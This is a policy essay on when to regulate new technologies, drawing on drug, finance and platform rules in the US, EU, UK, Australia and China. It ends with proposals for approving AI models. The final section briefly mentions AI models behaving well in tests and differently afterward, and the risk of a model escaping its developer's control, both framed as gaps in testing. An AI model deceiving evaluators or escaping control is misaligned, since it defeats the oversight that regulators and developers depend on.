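Let *E* be 10, *D* 20, *L* 30 and *H* 100. If a late rule has a 50 percent chance of passing, the expected loss from waiting is 20 + 15 + 50 = 85 when the technology is dangerous. Acting early is better if *p* is more than 10/85, or about 0.12. If a late rule has a 90 percent chance of passing, the expected loss falls to 57 and the threshold rises to about 0.18.

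So if late rules are harder to establish for platforms than they were for drugs, a smaller chance of danger is enough to justify acting early. The effect is modest in this example, where the threshold is 0.08 if a late rule is impossible and 0.20 if it is certain. Experts may easily differ by more than 0.12 in their estimates of the chance that a new technology is dangerous.

The most important thing the example leaves out is the benefits that people lose when an early rule turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the rule also blocks benefits worth 40 if the technology would have been safe. The expected cost of acting early is then 10 + 40(1 − *p*), and the thresholds are much higher:

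| Chance that a late rule passes | Cost of waiting if the technology is dangerous | Threshold for *p* | Threshold with lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 57 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The example also assumes that the early rule works, but its drafters might target the wrong feature, and a bad early law may be very hard to repeal. It leaves out what legislators learn by waiting, which might make the late rule cheaper or better.

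Collingridge would probably have rejected the calculation, because he thought nobody could know *p* for a new technology. But legislators have to either act or wait, and both choices imply a guess about the danger.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer has made the best-known case against early rules, notably in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, and that governments should deal with problems if they develop. He warns that lawmakers who act on their worst fears will forbid many things that would have turned out well, and that nobody will notice the loss because those inventions will never exist. Peltzman's critics and defenders had the same difficulty in counting the drugs that companies never developed.

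Thierer makes exceptions for some harms, including those that are highly probable, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. For most other risks, he would rely on lawsuits, recalls and what he calls soft law, which includes codes of conduct, technical standards and agency guidance.

Critics of early regulation often cite the internet. The Mercatus Center's *Steampunk Regulation, Medical Technology, and the IT Revolution* describes an imaginary prophet in 1990 who warns that the web and cell phones will bring fraud, identity theft and cyberbullying. The prophet would have been right, but these technologies have also brought enormous benefits.

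Medical devices also provide some evidence. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device that the FDA moved into a less strict category with types it did not. Deregulation led to more and better new technology, especially from small and inexperienced firms. Rates of serious injury and death did not measurably rise. For some types they fell, possibly because makers of less regulated devices are more exposed to lawsuits and so take more care.

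The Mercatus example shows that the internet was worth having, but not that every rule would have destroyed it. If online services had been liable for libels they knew about, as bookshops were, some forums would have closed or become more cautious, but email and online shopping would probably still have developed. The example also undermines Collingridge's claim that nobody can foresee the harms, which is one of the usual reasons for waiting to regulate.

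Another objection is that the people who gain from a new technology are often not the ones it harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes the harms as often "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". Few victims of such harms know whom to blame or have enough at stake to sue.

Section 230 is the most serious difficulty in applying permissionless innovation to platforms. The approach relies on companies paying for the harm they cause, but Section 230 protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Device makers in Rogers' study could release products more easily but still had to worry about lawsuits. Many supporters of permissionless innovation think Section 230 was essential to the internet's success. They may be right, but then they can't point to lawsuits as the main safeguard against harm.

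### Does law really lag behind?

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) thinks lawyers should be wary of describing law and technology as competitors in a race. Most inventions need no new law. For example, the rules for manual can openers also work for electric ones. She distinguishes four kinds of legal problem that a new technology can cause: people may want a special law to restrict or encourage it, courts may be unsure how an existing rule applies to it, a rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for a rule may have disappeared.

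Her categories help show who can fix a problem. If judges disagree about whether recommending a video counts as publishing it, the Supreme Court can settle the question. But COPPA's protection ends at 13, and no court can extend it to 14-year-olds.

Lawyers often suggest writing laws in general terms that don't mention any technology. Bennett Moses thinks good drafting isn't enough by itself, because nobody can foresee every new kind of conduct. Agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules. General wording can still last a long time. Congress gave the FTC power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938, and the agency used it against Facebook more than 70 years later. But such wording gives a company little idea in advance of what it may do.

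In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the old general rules on fraud, contracts and negligence can deal with most new technology, while special statutes preserve the assumptions of the year they were written. One of his case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed mainly at hackers. Prosecutors later used it against people who had permission to use a computer but broke the rules for using it, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

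This is a good argument against writing detailed technology laws early. But Section 230 is also a special statute from the early internet, and it displaced the kind of general law that Dickinson trusts.

The pacing problem is a poor explanation for much of the delay in Congress. The FTC asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000. Since 2022, Congress has argued mainly about state laws and the right to sue, and new apps do not change either argument. When members agreed about TikTok in 2024, they passed a law in about seven weeks. Many of the features now in dispute are also old. Facebook introduced its "like" button in 2009, and YouTube began playing the next video automatically in 2015.

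Food chemistry was also ahead of the law before 1906, but rivalry among trades delayed the bills. The speed of technology better explains why platform rules are hard to write well, since a company can replace a banned feature with another that has much the same effect.

### How the FDA handled software

An agency can respond to a new technology without making a binding rule. The law professor Tim Wu argued in 2011 that this is often best, because a formal rule may be premature and hard to change. He recommended what he called "threats", such as guidance documents and warning letters that tell companies what the agency is likely to do.

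In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) replies that such threats can harden into weak, outdated policy. His main example is the FDA's treatment of computerized medical devices. Software errors in one such device, a radiation machine called the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987.

In 1989 the FDA drafted a general policy on which software it would regulate as a medical device. Medical software then became far more common and varied. The FDA concluded that the draft no longer covered the issues and withdrew it in 2005, after 16 years, according to the agency's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019).

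The FDA issued instructions in May 2005 on what software makers should submit for review, and didn't replace them until June 2023. Thompson, a lawyer quoted by Epstein Becker Green, said companies had mostly been working without guidance because the agency no longer followed the 2005 version.

In other areas the FDA has changed its mind often. Its 2022 guidance on software that helps doctors make decisions removed exemptions that a 2019 draft had offered, as Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) explains. The agency revised that guidance again at the start of 2026, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Guidance is easier to change than a rule, but an agency may still not change it at the right time.

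Cortez preferred the way the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) dealt with internet providers. The agency began with informal principles against blocking websites and soon turned them into binding rules. But a court struck down most of those rules in 2014. The commission adopted stronger ones in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025. Cortez may still be right that guidance should be a short first step, but a binding rule won't last if the agency's legal authority is in doubt.

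### Lessons from finance

Philipp Paech, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote a working paper for the OECD on what digital regulators can learn from banking. In his summary, *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, he argues that financial regulators before 2008 faced the same problems that platforms now pose. Firms operated across borders, invented products faster than legislators could respond, and knew much more than their supervisors did.

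Before the crisis, firms outside ordinary banking supervision were doing about $60 trillion of bank-like business. Regulators could not act on risks they could not see, so Paech recommends reporting duties before anyone knows exactly which other rules are needed. Collingridge's reasoning implies something similar for platforms.

Paech also wants regulators to judge a business by what it does rather than what it calls itself. A fund that promises customers their money back at any time can suffer a run, whether or not it is legally a bank. Under such a rule, an agency can cover a new product without waiting for a new statute. He thinks delay is itself harmful because business practices become more entrenched every year.

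His other lesson is to prepare for emergencies. Officials improvised when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but they had procedures ready for Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and handled its failure in a more orderly way. That bank is an awkward example of success, though, because Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that weaker supervision contributed to the failure. Legislators can lose interest in a rule once the crisis that prompted it has faded.

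Paech acknowledges that the comparison with finance has limits. After 2008, supervisors in different countries agreed that they wanted stability. Governments disagree about how to balance privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, so better coordination can't settle what platform rules should achieve. Banks' losses in 2008 also showed up in their accounts within months, while researchers are still arguing about the effects of social media.

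### Rules that can change

Reformers have proposed several ways to keep rules up to date, often under the name of adaptive regulation. The evidence for them is mixed.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries a new product on a limited number of real customers while a regulator watches and sometimes relaxes the normal rules. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in 2020 that firms raised about 15 percent more capital in the two years after entering it. This shows that the sandbox helped firms attract investors, but it doesn't measure whether customers were safer. A small trial would also miss some of a platform's effects, such as what happens in a school when everybody joins.

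A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. *The Innovation State* (2015) recommends them for fast-changing technologies. Brookings' *Moving to Regulatory Standard Time for Rapidly Developing Technology* gives an example from cable television. In 1992 Congress restricted exclusive deals for channels that cable companies owned, and required the FCC to review the restriction after ten years. The FCC extended it twice, then let it expire in 2012 and began judging deals case by case.

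But temporary rules often become permanent. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years. It kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

Sunset clauses also change who benefits from deadlock. If Section 230 had to be renewed every ten years, platforms would have needed a majority in Congress to keep it. But if a new rule restricting platforms had a sunset clause, its opponents could end it by blocking the renewal vote.

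Another proposal is to set goals and let companies decide how to meet them. New Zealand did this in the early 1990s with a building code that required walls to keep water out but left builders more freedom to choose how. Many used new materials and designs that let water in, and the timber frames rotted where owners couldn't see them. A 2009 estimate put the damage at about 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion. The code was not the only cause, but its failure suggests that a broad goal works poorly when nobody checks the results for years. A duty of care for platforms would have the same weakness unless it came with regular testing.

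The FDA has tried to adapt its approval process. In 2017 it began a pilot program with nine companies, including Apple and Fitbit, to see whether it could review a software maker's individual products less after assessing the company's general standards. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez warned that such experiments also needed evaluation. The agency ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to go further.

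Later that year Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. The maker of a medical device can now submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the agency has approved the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

A regulator could solve part of the problem of defining what counts as a new feed by letting a video service adjust its ranking within stated limits, as long as the service kept measuring the effects on sleep and mood in a sample of users. But the regulator would need people who could tell whether a service's plan was sound or misleading. The law professor Cary Coglianese thinks regulators of new technology need skilled staff more than anything else.

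## Digital rules that were established outside the United States

If digital technology itself made late rules hard to pass, legislatures in other countries should have failed as well. Their citizens use mostly the same apps as Americans do, or close equivalents, and the apps were popular long before most of these laws. Yet several of them have passed rules that Congress has not:

| Rule | First official draft | Passed | Main duties in force |
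|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | January 2012 | April 2016 | May 2018 |
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | October 2022 | August 2023 for the first very large platforms |
| EU Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | May 2021 | October 2023 | March and July 2025 |
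| Australia's minimum age for social media accounts | November 2024 | November 2024 | December 2025 |

A legislature can enact rules for platforms long after they have become large. Facebook was 14 years old when the European privacy law took effect and 19 when the Digital Services Act first applied to it. The European Parliament approved the Digital Services Act by 539 to 54 and the Digital Markets Act by 588 to 11. Australia's parliament passed its age limit about a week after the government introduced the bill. Legislatures have been much less successful at making these rules work than at passing them.

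### Why these legislatures could act

European courts let legislatures restrict speech if the restriction is proportionate to a good reason. This test is easier to satisfy than the strictest American one, but some laws still fail it. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down most of a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hateful posts. Australia has no First Amendment, but its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. In November 2026 the court heard two challenges on that basis to the country's age limit for social media, one of them from the online forum Reddit, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

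A European directive of 2000 also protected online services from lawsuits. But a service can lose that protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, a condition that an American court had refused to apply in Kenneth Zeran's case. The Digital Services Act kept this rule and added new duties, so the act's supporters did not have to repeal anything first.

Most of the platforms that Europeans and Australians use are foreign, so strict rules threaten fewer local jobs. This can't be the whole explanation, because China regulated Alibaba and Tencent, two of its own largest companies. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), nearly half of the companies with services on the EU's list of very large platforms and search engines are not American. The list includes European companies such as Zalando and Booking.com.

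A British or Australian government usually controls the lower house and does not need the 60 votes that most bills require in the US Senate. In the EU, the dispute over preemption helped legislation because companies that operated across Europe preferred one law to 27 national ones, much as American food manufacturers had wanted a single federal law. Most national governments accepted a single law.

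Europe also had more to build on. The EU adopted a general data protection directive in 1995, before Google existed, and every member state had an agency to enforce it. The 2016 privacy law tightened that early rule, so the Digital Markets Act and the Australian age limit are better examples of legislatures starting late with little to build on.

Platform power explains little of why Europe and Australia enacted digital rules that the United States did not, since Europeans and Australians are about as attached to Instagram and YouTube as Americans are.

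### The European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organization that handles personal data in the EU, from Google to a village dentist. Organizations need a legal reason to use the data, such as the person's consent or a contract. People can ask for a copy of their data and in many cases have it deleted. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

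A company deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok that country is Ireland, so one small country's agency leads most of the biggest cases.

One complaint shows how long this can take. On the day the law took effect in May 2018, a group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalized advertising. The Irish authority was inclined to accept Meta's legal argument, but other countries' authorities overruled it, and in January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million. Meta then tried a different legal justification, and later that year began charging a monthly fee to Europeans who refused personalized advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined Meta €200 million for this under the Digital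 Markets Act. That December, more than seven years after the complaint, Meta agreed to offer users a clearer choice of less personalized advertising.

European authorities had imposed about €7 billion in GDPR fines by early 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The largest was €1.2 billion, against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In late 2025 the EU set deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations, but the deadlines don't apply until 2027.

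### What the privacy law changed

Economists have found the law's harms easier to measure than its benefits. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps left the store, and new arrivals fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. The paper's economic model implies that users will benefit about a third less from apps in the long run. That figure is the least certain because it depends on how much people would have liked apps that nobody made. The study had no good comparison group, since the law affected most of the store at once.

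Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman made a better comparison for investment, using venture capital deals for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the law. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. This was a short-run result, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how strict the authorities would be.

The effect on tracking was smaller than the law's supporters had hoped. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside companies, such as advertising networks, that each site allowed to collect data on its visitors. The average count fell by 15 percent just after the law took effect but recovered by the end of 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small companies than Google, so the market also became more concentrated. Konrad Kollnig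 and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in tracking by outside companies.

Some people did use their new rights. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied data from online travel companies and found that the number of trackable visitors fell by about 12.5 percent. The companies could track the remaining visitors for longer, perhaps because the people who opted out used to delete their cookies, so each had looked like several visitors who could be tracked only briefly.

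These results are evidence against the GDPR's design more than against late regulation in general. The GDPR applied most of the same duties to a two-person startup as to Google, which had far more lawyers to handle them. The EU's later laws reserved their heaviest duties for the largest companies. None of the studies puts a value on privacy, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

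### Risk assessments for very large platforms

The Digital Services Act imposes special duties on services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. These services must assess and reduce the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to minors and to users' mental health. Peers lists other duties, such as paying for independent audits, publishing a database of advertisements and giving researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue.

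Ellen Goodman, an American law professor, had similarly argued that outsiders should be able to inspect algorithms, even if they had no power to change them. She compared algorithms to the farms and meatpacking plants that officials began inspecting after *The Jungle*.

The duty to assess risks partly avoids the problem of tracing harm to a feed. The European Commission can act if TikTok failed to examine a risk properly or did too little about it, without proving that the app made a particular teenager depressed. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had done both with endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. An American plaintiff would have had to persuade a jury that these features had caused an injury.

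Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks. This comes closer to approval regulation than anything in American law on digital platforms, although platforms don't need permission to launch the feature. In April 2024 TikTok released an app in France and Spain that rewarded people with points for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. The Commission opened a case within weeks. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU.

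Few cases have moved that quickly. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, more than two years after the duties began. X was fined €120 million because the blue check marks it sold misled users, and because its advertising database and its data access for researchers were inadequate. In July 2026 the Commission fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress €550 million, the largest penalty under the Act to that point, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). In both cases, investigators could document the failure without measuring anyone's state of mind.

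Other investigations are still open. On December 3, 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, in a case it had opened in April 2024. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), Europeans had seen these ads billions of times, and some used AI-generated videos of public figures to promote fake investments. Meta had written its first four annual risk assessments as required, but the risk stayed largely unchanged and the fraud continued. Meta can reply before the Commission makes a final decision. A post by the European Commission (2026) also lists a preliminary finding against TikTok in November.

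Companies can avoid a fine by making binding promises. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that in November the Commission accepted Meta's offer to simplify how users report illegal content and complain about Meta's decisions.

Companies have also gone to court over whether the strictest duties apply to them. Peers notes that Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed. Meanwhile they have to comply, because the EU's highest court overturned an order that had let Amazon delay publishing its advertising database.

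The Act has worked fairly well for new products. In August 2026 the Commission added the games platform Roblox and the forum Reddit to its list, along with ChatGPT, which it classified as a search engine. ChatGPT did not exist when the legislature passed the Act, but the Commission could include it because the Act defines services by what they do and how many people use them.

### Rules for gatekeepers

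The Digital Markets Act deals with competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", a few companies such as Apple, Google and Meta that control how other businesses reach customers. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above competitors' or stop app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It also needs a user's consent to combine personal data from different services.

Older competition law already covered some of this behavior, but enforcing it was slow. The Commission opened an investigation in 2010 into whether Google favored its own shopping service, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. It had to analyze the market and show that Google's conduct harmed competition. The Digital Markets Act forbids such conduct in advance. The Commission opened its first cases under the Act in March 2024 and, 13 months later, fined Apple €500 million and Meta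 €200 million.

Google's case took 28 months, although the law sets a target of 12. In July 2026 the Commission fined it €890 million for favoring its own search services and restricting developers in its app store (Stanciuc, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*, 2026). The fine is about a day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The threat of further penalties matters more, since Google had 60 days to comply or risk periodic payments of up to 5 percent of its worldwide revenue (Rao, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine*, 2026).

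Google replied that its earlier changes to search had reduced bookings for European travel businesses, and that the new app store rules could weaken its security checks. Google would have reason to say this even if it were false, but the rules have clearly had some drawbacks for users. Europeans have been able to install competing app stores on their iPhones since 2024, but they have also had to wait longer for some Apple features. Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) observes that the delay of Apple's new AI version of Siri turned a debate among specialists into an issue for consumers, and that the law's measurable benefits remain unclear.

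Slow enforcement alone is poor evidence that digital industries are harder to regulate than food and drugs were. Two or three years is a long time for a case about a product that changes weekly, but food and drug regulation has often been slower. The FDA is still finishing the review of old drugs that Congress ordered in 1962, and the 1906 Act hardly restrained patent medicines for three decades.

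### Britain's Online Safety Act

The British law was partly a response to a death that officials could connect to a platform. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. In 2022 a coroner found that this material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Her father campaigned for regulation while Parliament considered the bill.

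The Online Safety Act requires services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and to protect children from some content that is legal for adults. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) praised an early version for regulating companies' procedures more than individual posts, because such rules can adapt to new kinds of content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

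Since July 2025, pornographic sites have had to check the ages of visitors from Britain, and so have social media services that allow certain harmful content. Many people got around the checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. Ofcom reported that daily VPN use more than doubled to over 1.4 million people in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. British visits to pornographic sites fell by about a third, but nobody can tell how much of the drop was due to people switching to VPNs.

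More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act, and the government refused. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, has had more trouble with small foreign sites. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay, and had already sued Ofcom in an American court, alleging that it had violated 4chan's right to free speech. The First Amendment may stop Ofcom from collecting a fine from a company whose staff and money are in the United States, though it does not limit the British Parliament. As a last resort, Ofcom can ask a British court to have such a site blocked.

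### Australia's minimum age

Australia tried a much simpler rule. Since December 10, 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms had removed or restricted 4.7 million accounts by the middle of that month, and blocked another 310,000 by early March, according to The Star's *'A minute to get around it'* (2026). Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts must have been duplicates or no longer in use.

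Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. The online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterward. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports these results:

| Share of children who | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
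| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

About seven in ten children who had accounts before the law still had at least one afterward. Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch YouTube without an account, and some use a parent's. Children usually open more accounts as they get older, and the survey had no comparison group to account for this, so the law may have prevented more than the figures show. It may also have prevented less, because some children may have hidden an account that they were no longer supposed to have.

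The children had kept their accounts without much effort. Half of those who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another 37 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18 percent said that an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN. The regulator, eSafety, had noted in an earlier compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, as one would expect when so few had stopped using social media.

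Independent researchers found much the same. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 teenagers aged 12 to 17. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Newspapers reported this as a failure, but the law may have had some effect. According to Carroll (2026), in *'Worrying' study shows Australia's social media ban has made no 'meaningful difference'*, daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds while it rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. But daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds, and groups this small can differ by chance.

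Network effects are part of the reason. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes a survey of 507 Australian teenagers in which only about 27 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds complied with the ban. Most of the others said they stayed because their friends had. Platforms would remove this reason if they closed nearly all of the accounts at once, but not by closing a quarter of them. The same research team surveyed teenagers again in June and found that the ban was still having little impact, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*.

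Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote a commentary on the study by Barnes and colleagues, concluded that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*). The government responded in June by proposing to double the maximum fine of A$49.5 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines*). By October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Stanciuc, 2026, *Social media ban*).

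Age limits are harder to enforce online than in a shop, where a cashier can see that a customer is about 12. A platform has to estimate a user's age from a photograph or past behavior, or ask everyone for identification, which adults may reasonably dislike. Congress would face the same difficulty because it comes from the technology.

### China's rules on algorithms

China regulated recommendation algorithms before any of the democracies did. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies must let users turn off personalized recommendations and may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. They must also register with the Cyberspace Administration, the state's internet regulator, any algorithm that could influence public opinion. Because the rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", they protect both consumers and the Communist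 Party's control of information.

Chinese officials can act very quickly. They opened a competition case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, less than four months later. No Chinese company could realistically expect an independent court to stop them. This speeds up enforcement, but it also leaves companies and users with little protection against a bad rule.

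Independent evidence on the effects of the algorithm rules is scarce, but researchers have studied an earlier Chinese rule on video games. In 2019 the government limited players under 18 to 90 minutes on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analyzed more than seven billion hours of playing time and found no meaningful fall in heavy play. Their data covered one part of the industry and did not separate children from adults, so the study could have missed a fall among children alone. Even with its extensive power, the government had trouble enforcing the first rule, and in 2021 it tightened the limit to three hours a week.

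### American pressure and European doubts

American politics also affects whether other countries enforce their rules. The Trump administration regards European fines on American technology companies as unfair trade barriers and has threatened tariffs in response. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act.

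The European Commission fined Google in July 2026 even though new American tariffs were looming, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). American pressure had therefore not stopped enforcement, but it may have delayed cases or reduced fines. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the Commission does not publish the fines it decided against.

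Some of the doubts come from Europe itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the GDPR. Its proposal would narrow what counts as personal data, make it easier to use such data to train AI, and require companies to report fewer data leaks. Supporters argue that the present rules hold back European companies, and the studies of apps and investment provide some evidence for this. Privacy groups reply that the largest American companies would gain the most.

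But Europe is also considering new restrictions. The same month, the European Parliament called for a minimum age for social media, and France, Spain and Greece have since said they will pursue their own bans, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

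## Whether AI can be regulated before it matures

Most Americans were already using platforms by the time Congress seriously considered regulating them. Congress may still be able to regulate AI at an earlier stage, although parts of the industry have matured very quickly.

### Early or late

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people use AI. A few companies build nearly all of the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five of these companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new facilities and equipment, much of it for AI data centers. Companies that have spent this much have a strong reason to resist rules that would slow their sales.

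AI's customers and firms suggest that regulation is already late, but the product itself is much less settled. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of AI, notes that no model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing on the field's most widely used multiple-choice test. By 2024, the best models matched human experts on it. Models now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because models are changing this quickly, a rule that fits them in 2026 may no longer fit by 2028.

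AI may present both halves of the Collingridge dilemma at once, because a great deal of money already depends on it while its most serious effects are still unknown.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who writes about AI, called for a regulator like the FDA to evaluate AI systems before companies deployed them widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing at the same hearing. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

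*Certified Safe* describes how approval could work, based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's process for new aircraft. A company would need permission before training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power. To get it, the company would have to describe the model, estimate how its abilities would develop and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. The company could release the model only after it passed every experiment, and only under the conditions in its certificate.

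The proposal relies on the safety record of American airlines, which had very few deaths between 2010 and 2024. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates those airlines, also certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in Indonesia in 2018 and one in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

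Libertarian groups opposed an AI regulator from the start. One of them, the Cato Institute, expects that the industry would capture the regulator and that governments would use it against companies they disliked. It considers this risk especially high for AI because models produce writing and other expression. The FDA's critics raise similar objections to drug approval, but Congress has kept it.

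### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether approval regulation is good policy. In 2024 they doubted whether AI met any of the conditions that make such regulation workable for drugs.

An AI model is harder to define than a drug's molecule. Customers can change its behavior by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or by connecting it to software that lets it act online. It is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product, or whether test results for one version apply to another. Legislators have used the amount of computation in training as a rough way to decide which models to cover. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but this threshold doesn't determine which modified models need new tests.

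Testing an AI model at release may also be too late, because thieves can steal an unreleased model and its developer can use it internally. A failed drug, by contrast, sits on a shelf. This concern has grown since 2024, because the leading labs now have stronger models than the ones they sell.

The firms are easy to name, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that outsiders know much less about them than about banks. American banks report hundreds of figures every quarter, and in 2022 government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners. Regulated companies become easier to observe partly because they have to set up departments to deal with the regulator. State laws have started this process for AI by requiring large developers to publish safety plans, but these laws do much less about the many businesses that build products on someone else's model.

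Tests that measure risk are probably the most important missing condition. Drug trials look for known kinds of injury in large groups of patients, but an AI model could do harm that nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial firms before 2008, which did not include a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during a test and differently afterward.

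Testing has advanced most for hacking, where it is easy to check whether a model has broken into a system. A regulator could now set a meaningful test for that ability. But for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, researchers still have nothing comparable to the standard measurements of liver damage used in drug testing.

A regulator also has to know that tests are taking place. American drug trials need federal clearance, which makes them hard to hide, but even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. AI developers have no comparable history of disclosure and have commercial reasons to keep their tests private. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so data center operators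 could report it, but they would have more trouble noticing a small modification to an existing model.

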